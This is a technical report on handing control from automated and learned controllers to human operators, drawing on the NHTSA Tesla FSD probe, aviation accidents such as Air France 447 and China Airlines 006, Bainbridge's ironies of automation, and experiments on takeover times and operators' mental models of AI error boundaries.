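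Several of NHTSA's requests would help to reconstruct the handover second by second. The agency asks how long the monitor takes to detect an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. For each crash, it asks for the interval between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asks for Tesla's research on drivers' reaction times, and for material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

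NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether these changes made the monitor miss more real cases. For two versions of the monitor, it requests the numbers of correct alerts, false alarms and misses, the size of the training data, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. The questions about training data suggest that the monitor is itself a learned model, so its limits may be as hard to state as those of the controller it checks.

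The agency also suspects some drivers didn't know that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla to explain 15 public claims about the system, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have had little reason to prepare for a takeover in fog.

NHTSA has not found that the monitor is defective. It says that the available data "raise concerns", and it is analysing six more incidents that may be related. The nine crashes don't give a miss rate, because NHTSA has not published how often the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver took over without trouble. The true number of crashes may be higher, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying them all consistently. Outsiders can check little of this, because nearly all of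 the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

Tesla had to answer most of the questions by 12 August 2026. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about reducing false detections to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to find and compile supporting studies. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

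### Where a person can take over in time

The table compares how much warning the monitors described so far give with how long a person needs to take over. The human times come from driving studies because comparable figures for pilots and robot operators are scarcer. These times are only a rough guide outside cars.

| Situation | Lead time of the warning | Time a person needs | Is a handover feasible? |
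|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in a simulated flight test | 0.25 s | 0.69 s in the fastest driving experiment | Doubtful, even for a pilot already holding the controls |
| Humanoid robot about to fall | 0.58 s on average | At least as long, plus any delay in the data link | No |
| Tesla FSD in the crashes NHTSA reviewed | None, or just before impact | About 3 to 5 s, including braking, for an average driver at 20 m/s | No |
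| Simulated lane keeping with an uncertainty monitor | Several seconds | About 3 to 5 s if attentive, up to 12 s if distracted | Often for an attentive driver, not reliably for a distracted one |
| Level 3 car under the UN rule | At least 10 s before an automatic stop begins, barring a severe fault | Up to about 10 s for a first input, 35 to 40 s for steady steering | Usually, with the automatic stop as a fallback |
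| Car 2 km from a mapped limit at 20 m/s | 100 s | 35 to 40 s for steady steering | Yes |
| Delivery robot that has stopped safely | Several minutes of waiting time | Time to connect and understand the scene | Yes, if an operator is free |

In power grids and industrial plants, how early a warning must come depends on how fast a disturbance develops. Control-room staff may need much of the warning time to work out what the process is doing.

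A warning that comes too late for a person may still be early enough for an automatic system, such as a car's automatic brakes. If a warning gives less time than the slowest likely operator needs, the developer should send it to a backup controller first. The person can take over once the machine has stopped or reached a state where it can wait safely. If there is no such state and the warning can't come earlier, either the person must stay in control throughout, or the controller must be used only in conditions where no one will have to take over at short notice.

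## Why handovers come when the situation is hardest

In real use, a handover usually happens because something has gone wrong or soon will, so the operator tends to receive control in worse conditions than usual. There are several causes, not all of which apply equally to learned controllers. In experiments on takeover times, by contrast, the researchers decide when the driver has to take over.

### Bainbridge's argument

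The classic account is psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where a computer handled normal operation and an operator had to take over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argued that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, yet leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting that work.

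The operator is also badly prepared for these tasks. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Because this skill fades without use, a former expert who has spent months watching a computer may cause the same swings. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the operator's own corrections.

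An operator who wasn't controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides readings, the picture they built up included predictions and decisions, for example that a tank would soon be full and that a certain pump should stop first. Someone who has to act at once must do so without it. Drivers need far less time to steady a car, probably because they can see most of what matters through the windscreen.

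Bainbridge concludes that an operator who takes over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be the opposite. Her paper is a short essay that draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how handovers turned out. The figure of 15 to 30 minutes comes from observing working practice, not from an experiment. But later accidents have supported her concerns. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, adds that operators have to intervene at the worst possible time, after a malfunction that would challenge even a fully proficient person. Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

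### The selection effect

Handovers can be unusually hard even if the operator has lost no skill. Suppose that 2 per cent of a controller's operating hours are hard and the rest are easy. The controller hands over in 20 per cent of the hard hours and 0.1 per cent of the easy ones. A person would succeed in 90 per cent of the hard hours and 99.9 per cent of the easy ones. The table shows the results over 100,000 hours.

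| | Hard hours | Easy hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Handovers | 400 | 98 | 498 |
| Handovers in which the person succeeds | 360 | 97.9 | 457.9 |

About 80 per cent of handovers come in hard hours, although only one hour in fifty is hard. A person who controlled the machine all the time would succeed in 99.7 per cent of hours, but the same person succeeds in only about 92 per cent of handovers. The person's failure rate is 27 times higher in handovers only because the controller runs the machine during most of the easy hours.

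The problems Bainbridge describes add to this. If lacking a current picture of the situation cuts the person's success rate in hard hours from 90 to 80 per cent, the success rate after a handover falls to 84 per cent.

Making the controller better at easy hours makes the average handover harder. If the controller handed over in only 0.01 per cent of easy hours, 98 per cent of handovers would be hard. The operator would also get less practice, which fits Bainbridge's remark that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. A more cautious monitor has the opposite effect. If it requested a handover in 1 per cent of easy hours, the success rate after handovers would rise to 97 per cent, but about 40 of the 400 hard handovers would still fail. A high success rate means little unless the company also reports how many handovers were hard.

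### Rare conditions and lost sensors

Engineers who write a controller's rules leave out situations that are too complicated to specify, and many of these are also hard for people. The situations a learned controller cannot handle depend largely on its training data. If the data contain few examples of a condition because it is rare, people are likely to find it hard too. For example, recordings of ordinary driving contain little black ice, and most drivers have had little practice on it.

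The controller and the person may also rely on the same instruments. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots had to take over without reliable speed readings while the captain was out of the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system also switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight.

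The copilots' control inputs destabilised the aircraft, and it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed, killing all 228 people on board. The accident was avoidable, because the loss of the readings was temporary and the crew had a procedure for it. But the fault that ended automatic control also took away information the pilots needed to fly by hand. Fog can similarly obscure the view of both a car's cameras and its driver.

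### Faults hidden by compensation

If a fault develops slowly, a controller can keep a measured quantity steady by changing its commands, so an operator who watches only that quantity sees nothing unusual. Suppose a cooling valve is normally 40 per cent open, and deposits in a pipe force the controller to open it one percentage point further each day. The temperature stays normal for 60 days. Then the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to rise, and an operator who takes over has no spare cooling left.

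Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. She recommends that the automation also monitor variables for unusual movements, and that it fail obviously rather than degrade gradually.

China Airlines Flight 006 is a well-documented example. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, the engine stopped producing thrust. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The table uses flight recorder data from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

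| Time since the engine failed to respond | Control wheel | Bank of the wings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | Centred | About level |
| 1 min 20 s | 7° left | 2° left |
| 2 min 0 s | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 2 min 48 s | Near the limit | Level |
| 3 min 23 s | 22° left | 23° right |
| 3 min 40 s | 20° left | 64° right |

For the first two and a half minutes, the wings stayed within a few degrees of level. The only signs that the situation was getting worse were the falling airspeed and the position of the control wheel, which the captain wasn't holding. Once the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll to the right.

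The captain was concentrating on the airspeed. At 3 minutes 40 seconds he disconnected the autopilot because he wanted to lower the nose faster. Within about four seconds the wheel had returned to centre, which removed the correction to the left. It then moved well to the right. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, where both pilots became disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

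The NTSB found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But the agency named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was to correct the imbalance with the rudder and then disconnect the autopilot. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both crews handled it safely.

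Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames the design more than the NTSB does. He says that once the autopilot had reached its limit, the crew didn't have enough time to find the cause and act. The NTSB says they had more than enough time, but it counts from the loss of thrust. The NTSB is more convincing about the time available, because after the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft took another 50 seconds to bank 23 degrees to the right, and the attitude indicator showed this. But Norman is right that nothing drew the captain's attention to the wheel while there was still plenty of time.

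Norman also describes a fuel leak reported to NASA in 1987. The autopilot was correcting for the growing difference in weight between the wings without alerting the crew, who investigated only because the flight engineer noticed a falling fuel gauge. Norman suggests that a copilot flying by hand would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. He wants automation to give similar feedback about how much it is compensating.

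A simple monitor could do part of this. On Flight 006, an alert at half the autopilot's limit, or about 11.5 degrees of wheel, would have sounded 33 to 63 seconds before the wheel reached the limit and at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The monitor would have to average the wheel's position over several seconds to avoid false alarms from gusts.

The autopilot on Flight 006 was rule-based, with a known limit of 22.9 degrees, but a learned controller can mask faults in the same way. If a policy like Marquis and Farhood's compensates for an actuator failure, the crew might not notice it. Engineers can still track the size of a learned controller's commands, but they may not know how much it can compensate before it fails.

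### Failures that people would find easy to handle

Learned controllers also fail at things that people find simple, such as closing a box of an unfamiliar size, as in Agia's tests, or coping with a change in lighting. A person standing next to the robot would probably have no trouble with either. This weakens the claim that handovers come at the hardest moments, at least for robots that can stop and wait. Agia didn't compare the robots with people on the same runs, so his results don't show what share of handovers would be easy for a person.

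One study of human and AI judgement provides some indirect evidence, though none of its tasks involved controlling a machine. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted test items by whether the person, the AI system, both or neither got them right. On some data sets, people and AI systems tended to make different kinds of mistakes, and in a threat-detection task called Hidden Agenda, their errors hardly overlapped. Overall, though, a person could correct the AI system on relatively few items.

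A handover can be hard even when the situation is easy to understand, if the operator has little time. Anyone can see when old lane markings at roadworks lead off the road, but a driver who looks up from a phone one second before the car leaves the road can do very little.

### When handing over helps

Most of the monitors described so far estimate only whether the controller will fail. Handing over helps only if the person is less likely to fail than the controller, which depends on how strongly the person's failures are correlated with the controller's. A correlation of 1 means they always fail in the same situations, and 0 means their failures are unrelated.

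Suppose the person and the controller each fail in a share e of all situations, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. A share q of the monitor's alarms are correct, so without a handover the controller would fail after an alarm with probability q. If the alarm says nothing else about how hard the person will find the situation, a person who takes over fails with probability

qρ + e(1 − ρ).

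The handover therefore reduces the probability of failure by (q − e)(1 − ρ). The table shows the results when e is 2 per cent and one alarm in four is correct. The last column adds 5 percentage points for failures caused by the handover itself, for example because the person does not know the current situation.

| Correlation ρ | Controller fails without a handover | Person fails after taking over | Person fails, including handover problems |
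|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 9% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 20% | 25% |

Handing over no longer helps when the correlation between the controller's failures and the person's is 0.8. With weaker correlations it helps a great deal, even though the person does worse than usual. In the earlier example with hard and easy hours, the correlation is only about 0.1 if the controller would have failed in exactly the hours it handed over. Because failures are so rare overall, even this weak correlation means that the person fails in those hours at 27 times the usual rate. The handovers are still worthwhile, since the person succeeds in 92 per cent of those hours.

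Theoretical work on combining human and AI answers also finds that the benefit depends on how correlated their errors are. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that methods based on each side's confidence can beat the better of the two only if their errors are not too strongly correlated. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that if the errors are negatively correlated, so that one side tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision maker can use strategies that guarantee an improvement. But Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

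Developers can take the person's abilities into account when they train the system. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), one model answers questions and a second decides whether the first model or a human expert should answer each one. The second model learns from examples of the expert's decisions, so it can leave a difficult question to the first model when the expert would probably get it wrong too. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) goes further by training the first model to do well where the human is weak, instead of minimising its average error. For an aircraft, this might mean concentrating training on the faults that pilots handle worst. Both methods need records of how people perform in the relevant situations, and dangerous handovers may be too rare to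 provide many.

Handing over the whole decision can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an artificial example in which the machine sees one feature of each case, the expert sees another, and neither feature is always enough to find the right answer. If either decides alone, the other's information goes unused. An automated car stopped at roadworks could instead ask its driver whether a worker is waving it through, and continue to steer itself. This works only if the car can wait safely for the answer.

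## Sudden disengagement, gradual degradation and mode confusion

When a controller reaches its operating limits, it can disconnect at once, slow down or give up authority in stages, share control with the operator for a while, or bring the machine to a safe stop. Designers often combine these responses. Under the UN rule for automated lane keeping, for example, a car keeps driving after it requests a takeover and stops only if the driver doesn't respond.

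| Response at the limit | What the operator gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect at once | Full control, and a clear boundary if an alarm marks it | No time to prepare, and the automation's corrections vanish |
| Reduce speed or authority in stages | More time to understand the problem | Slower work, and more states to keep track of |
| Blend human and machine commands | No sudden change in how the machine handles | Doubt about who is in control |
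| Stop safely | Time to investigate without having to steer | An unfinished task, and sometimes a new hazard |

A sudden disconnection is most disruptive when the automation has been holding a large correction, as on China Airlines Flight 006, because the correction ends at the same moment.

In the earlier braking example, if the driver can see 100 metres ahead, halving the car's speed triples the time available for taking over. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to brake to a halt, which leaves 60 metres, or 3 seconds. At 10 metres per second, it needs only 10 metres, which leaves 90 metres, or 9 seconds.

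Blending can make the transfer smoother. The blended control on the VISTA jet changed the backup's share continuously. In a car, engineers can use haptic shared control, in which a motor turns the steering wheel with limited force. The driver can feel what the automation is doing and overpower it. To hand over, the system gradually removes the motor's force over a few seconds. A fade of two or three seconds might prevent a jolt, but it would end long before drivers like those in Merat and colleagues' simulator were steering steadily.

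If the steering motor's force fades while the driver's hands are off the wheel, the car is steered more and more weakly and the handover fails without warning. The system therefore has to measure the driver's grip or steering force and give up control only as the driver takes it.

### The dispute over graceful degradation

Engineers usually want graceful degradation, in which a faulty system loses some performance but keeps working. A robot with a weak motor, for example, might carry lighter loads instead of stopping. Lists that compared people with machines used to count this as a human strength. Bainbridge argued that designers should not try to reproduce graceful degradation in computers, because the person monitoring the machine would have trouble noticing a gradual decline. In her words, "automatic systems should fail obviously". She also pointed to experiments showing that even highly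 motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), which Bainbridge cites on this point, describes a crash that shows the danger of a failure that the crew does not notice. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light did not come on. The crew left the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they tried to fix the bulb. The autopilot disengaged without their noticing, and the aircraft began to descend in a slow spiral. An altitude chime sounded, and a radar operator who had seen the descent asked an ambiguous question over the radio, but the crew never detected the loss of height and flew into the ground.

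An obvious failure can mislead people too. Wiener and Curry also describe a twin-engine Nord 262 on which an automatic device feathered the right propeller shortly after takeoff, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was supposed to do this only when an engine lost power, so that the crew wouldn't shut down the wrong one. The right engine had lost no power, but a hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the plane came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

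Supporters of graceful degradation can reply that a system may degrade gradually and still announce each step. In fog, a car could slow from 100 to 60 kilometres per hour and display the reason to the driver. An autopilot could keep correcting for a failed engine while displaying how much of its control range it had used. This is compatible with Bainbridge's own recommendation that automation should monitor variables for unusual movements.

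How quickly performance declines matters less than whether the operator can see the decline. Suppose a car is 0.9 metres from the lane edge when it starts to drift sideways, and the driver notices once it has moved 0.3 metres. The driver then has 1.2 seconds before the car crosses the line if it drifts at 0.5 metres per second, or 6 seconds at 0.1 metres per second, so the slower failure is easier to deal with. But if the automation hides the problem by correcting for it, as the autopilot on Flight 006 did, the driver gets no early sign.

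Real drivers' threshold for noticing a failure varies. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found that the severity of a steering failure and how mentally busy drivers were both affected how long drivers took to respond, how much that delay varied and how they corrected the car.

Announced degradation is therefore better than an abrupt disconnection in most cases, provided the automation can detect its own decline. When it can't, the operator gets no announcement, and Bainbridge's warning applies in full.

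### How pilots lose track of modes

Each stage of a gradual handover adds another state that the operator has to recognise, and airliners show how hard this can be. An autopilot has many modes, which determine what it controls and which target it follows. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about the current mode. Researchers call the result an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something its crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did expect.

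Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots use the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. Pilots select its modes, but the system also changes mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when a pilot's setting would make the flight unsafe. On the Boeing 737-300, if a pilot selects a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb and that rate is too high, the system switches to another mode to protect the airspeed, and the aircraft no longer climbs at the chosen rate.

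The same action can also have different effects at different times. During takeoff, the automatic throttle pushes the engine levers forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. After that, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. If a pilot abandons the takeoff at 40 knots and only pulls the levers back, the automatic throttle is still active and will push them forward again.

A mode can be active without doing what its name suggests. For example, a pilot with permission to land can engage the approach mode and expect the aircraft to descend, but the aircraft stays level if the pilot hasn't first selected a lower altitude on a separate panel.

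Sarter and Woods had surveyed pilots and observed their training before designing tests around such situations. Standard tasks, such as changing the route, did not seem to cause major difficulty, so the researchers turned to how well pilots understood the system's inner logic and kept track of what it was doing. The displays make this harder because the active modes appear as short labels on one instrument, the programmed route on another and some of the targets on a control panel, and the pilot has to combine them.

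### Air France Flight 447

On Air France Flight 447, a loud autopilot disengagement coincided with a much less noticeable change of mode. The table follows the sequence in the BEA's report, with times measured from the autopilot's disconnection.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | The autopilot disconnects with a light and an alarm, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flying pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. Within seconds, the stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
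| 0 min 11 s | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds, and then mentions "alternate law". |
| 0 min 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again after 29 seconds. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 0 min 42 s | Guidance bars reappear on the pilots' displays. |
| 0 min 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects maximum thrust and keeps pulling up. |
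| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Seconds later, the stall warning stops after 54 seconds. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The mode change was from the normal mode, or "law", to "alternate law". In normal law, the flight control computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the air, so a pilot can't stall the aircraft by pulling on the stick. The computers dropped this protection when they rejected the speed readings. The aircraft also became harder to handle in roll, because the stick now moved the control surfaces directly, while pitch control worked much as before. As the aircraft slowed, the pilot didn't have to pull harder to hold the nose up, as he would have in a conventional aircraft, so he lacked a physical cue that a stall was near.

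A message and small symbols on the displays showed that the protections had been lost, and the other pilot read part of this aloud. BEA considers it possible that the flying pilot did not fully take it in. He may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, and if so, the stall warning would have seemed false.

The flight director's guidance bars, which show a pilot where to point the nose to follow a selected path, probably added to the confusion. Before the failure, the selected path was level flight. The bars disappeared when the speed readings became unreliable. They later returned without any action by the crew, in a mode that targeted a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the new mode, and BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow the bars. Unlike the bars, the autopilot would have stayed off until somebody pressed a button. BEA questions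 whether the bars should return automatically, but also notes that the procedure for unreliable speeds includes switching the flight director off.

The stall warning then stopped when the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

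The flight computers' check for several blocked speed probes worked, but the crew saw only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of flight control law. No message identified the speed readings as the cause. Meanwhile, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

The autopilot on Flight 447 failed obviously, and the flying pilot took the controls at once, but he needed to know more, including why it had disconnected and which protections were left. The displays were only part of the explanation. BEA also criticises the pilot's abrupt inputs, the crew's failure to use the right procedure and the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Nobody can be certain what the pilots believed, but nearly all the crews in earlier incidents who heard a stall warning under similar conditions also considered it irrelevant,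 so the confusion was not unique to these two pilots.

A staged response might have helped. A backup could have kept the wings level, held the nose at its usual cruising angle and set a normal cruise thrust without an airspeed reading. It could have flown the aircraft through the half-minute before the left speed display recovered, giving the pilots time to find the cause. This is speculative, but the BEA notes that such brief stall warnings don't indicate danger as long as speed, nose angle and thrust are maintained.

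### Decline without a change of mode

Engineers had defined each mode on Flight 447, and a computer registered the moment of the switch, although the cockpit displayed the modes badly. The network on the Skywalker drone has only one mode, both in calm air and in wind far stronger than any in its training. Its performance may decline gradually from good to dangerous without any event that could trigger a warning light, so an operator can know which mode is active and still not know whether the controller is performing safely.

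Developers can create artificial stages from a monitor's score. Suppose a warehouse robot works at full speed while the score is below 0.5, slows to half speed and shows an amber light between 0.5 and 0.8, and stops and calls an operator above 0.8. If the score hovers around 0.5, the robot will keep changing speed. The developer can prevent this by requiring the score to fall to 0.4 before the robot speeds up again. Where an operator shares control, it may be safer for them to confirm the change before automation resumes, so that it doesn't return unnoticed, as the guidance bars did.

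The stages are only as informative as the score they are based on. If that score were disagreement between networks, the car in the earlier roadworks example would have left the road at full speed while showing a green light. This is arguably worse than no light, because the driver may take green as reassurance.

The display can instead show what the controller has detected and what it plans to do, so that the person can compare this with the real scene. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead but no marker for them on the display can tell that something is wrong, even though the automation has detected no problem. However, a network that goes straight from sensor readings to commands may have no list of detected objects to show. If it plans several actions ahead, the display can at least show its intended path.

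### Experiments with silent failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays with 48 drivers in a simulated level 2 car, half by day and half at night. Each driver met six silent failures, in which the car headed for a hazard without giving an alarm. Some hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. One group of drivers had no special display, and the other three groups saw boxes around detected objects, a green line for the planned path, or both, projected onto the view ahead. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing or the green line ran straight through it.

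In 32 of the 218 trials in the analysis, the driver never took over. The average margin before the simulated collision was 1.1 seconds, although the hazard, or a clue to it, had been visible for 8 to 15 seconds. The researchers counted any takeover in time as a success, and the simulator paused at that point, so the experiment doesn't show whether the driver would have avoided the collision. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared can stop before reaching a point 1.1 seconds ahead only if it is going slower than about 40 kilometres per hour when it starts braking.

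With no display, drivers rated their own awareness at 5.2 on average, and the highest rating was 7. The boxes alone raised these ratings by 0.61 points. The planned path did not significantly raise awareness, with or without the boxes. But on trust, where drivers' ratings ranged from 0 to 91, it raised ratings by 16 points alone and 21 points with the boxes. This is worrying because drivers trusted the car more without becoming measurably better at noticing its mistakes.

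None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who felt more aware were more likely to take over, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the displays help indirectly by improving awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just taken over in time may have given higher ratings because they had succeeded. The experiment also had only six drivers for each combination of display and lighting, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

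The researchers scripted the failures and edited the displays to match, so every failure came with a visible clue. A real system might draw a box around the pedestrian and still plan badly. The drivers had also practised with one silent failure beforehand and then met another every few minutes, so they were probably more alert than drivers whose cars rarely fail.

In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied how drivers responded to silent failures, in which the automation fails without warning. Some drivers were doing a visual task unrelated to driving, and according to Wang and colleagues' summary, they responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they had been driving by hand throughout.

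In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a takeover request shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average. That figure probably understates the value of an announcement, because an average takeover time can't include drivers who never take over. In Wang and colleagues' trials, drivers failed to take over about one time in seven.

However, people don't always act promptly when they notice a failure. Wiener and Curry mention an aircraft on autopilot that turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The pilot saw the error immediately, but the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees before he acted.

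### When stopping is hazardous

Stopping the machine avoids many of these problems, but only if it has a safe state to stop in. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Other systems, such as an aircraft in flight or a walking robot, have to stay stable instead. Even a machine that can stop may get in the way, as when stopped robotaxis block a street.

The danger of stopping can also change within seconds. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 accelerating for takeoff at Denver. At about 150 knots, just as the nose was due to lift, a false stall warning shook the control column. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, but the crew believed the warning and abandoned the takeoff. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and was severely damaged, and some passengers were injured. Abandoning the takeoff at 60 knots would probably have been harmless, because the brakes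 would have had to absorb less than a sixth of the energy.

A monitor that stops the machine at every alarm therefore needs an estimate of the risk of stopping in the current situation. Suppose one alarm in four is correct, and a failure leads to a crash in 10 per cent of cases. Continuing after an alarm then carries a 2.5 per cent risk of a crash. Stopping is safer only if it carries a smaller risk, which is likely in an empty car park but unlikely at the end of a runway.

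For machines that can't simply stop, Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops. If the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. If there is less time, operators can gain some by using responses they have practised until no thought is needed, which requires frequent training on a realistic simulator. If the failure takes only a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that they should not build the system.

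## Whether operators can learn where a controller will fail

People who work with a controller for long enough come to expect trouble in certain situations. A driver might notice that a car's automation often brakes for shadows under bridges, and get ready to accelerate before each one. Psychologists call these expectations a mental model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) defines it as a simplified representation of the world that people use to process new information and make predictions. An operator with an accurate mental model could take over before a failure without any alarm, even if nobody had written down the controller's limits.

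### Learning an error boundary from experience

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn an AI system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. A person who misjudges this boundary may accept a wrong output or override a correct one.

The researchers paid online workers to play a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line. For each object, a simulated AI system called Marvin recommended "defective" or "not defective". A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects on their own and could earn money only by learning when Marvin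 was wrong.

One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, then lost more money on small blue circles and learned to override Marvin on those too. After another mistake with a small red circle, the worker realised that colour didn't matter. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

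Workers earned more when a single combination of features, such as red and square, identified all of Marvin's errors than when there were two such combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Randomness also made the boundary harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule, and right about all the others, workers still improved with practice. But when Marvin was also wrong about 15 per cent of the other objects, the share of workers who chose the better action stayed close to 50 per cent. The payoffs may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's answer for objects outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a worker who gave up and always pressed "compute" lost little.

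The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and left out those who scored in the bottom quarter, to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the results may overstate how well people do.

Operators of learned controllers face a harder version of this task, because errors that follow a strict rule still look random to someone who can't see what the rule depends on. If slow position updates made the interception drone fail, for example, a pilot who didn't know the update rate would see it succeed on some flights and fail on others in the same weather.

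Operators also see fewer failures than the workers did. In a related experiment with the same game, Marvin was wrong in one of every five rounds, so a worker could expect about 15 errors in 75 rounds. If a controller failed once in 1,000 runs, its operator would need about 15,000 runs to see 15 failures.

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* argues that people need to analyse a system's behaviour as well as know how it was built. In that study, players who won more often with an AI partner judged its abilities more accurately, though this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

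### Updates that move the boundary

Retraining a controller can suddenly make an operator's mental model of it wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot always drops parcels wrapped in clear film, and its operator has learned to pack those by hand and leave the rest to the robot. After the developer installs a retrained controller, the robot may drop different parcels.

| Wrapping | Parcels per day | Old version would drop | New version would drop |
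|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Black plastic | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Other | 820 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 40 |

Working alone, the new version would drop 4 per cent of all parcels instead of 8. But the operator still packs only the clear-film parcels by hand, so the number dropped each day rises from 0 to 30. The operator also packs 70 parcels that the robot could now handle.

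*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measures this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the warehouse, the old version handled 920 parcels correctly and the new one handles 890 of those correctly, so the score is 97 per cent. Even with a high score, a serious problem is still possible if the new errors come where the operator has learned to trust the robot.

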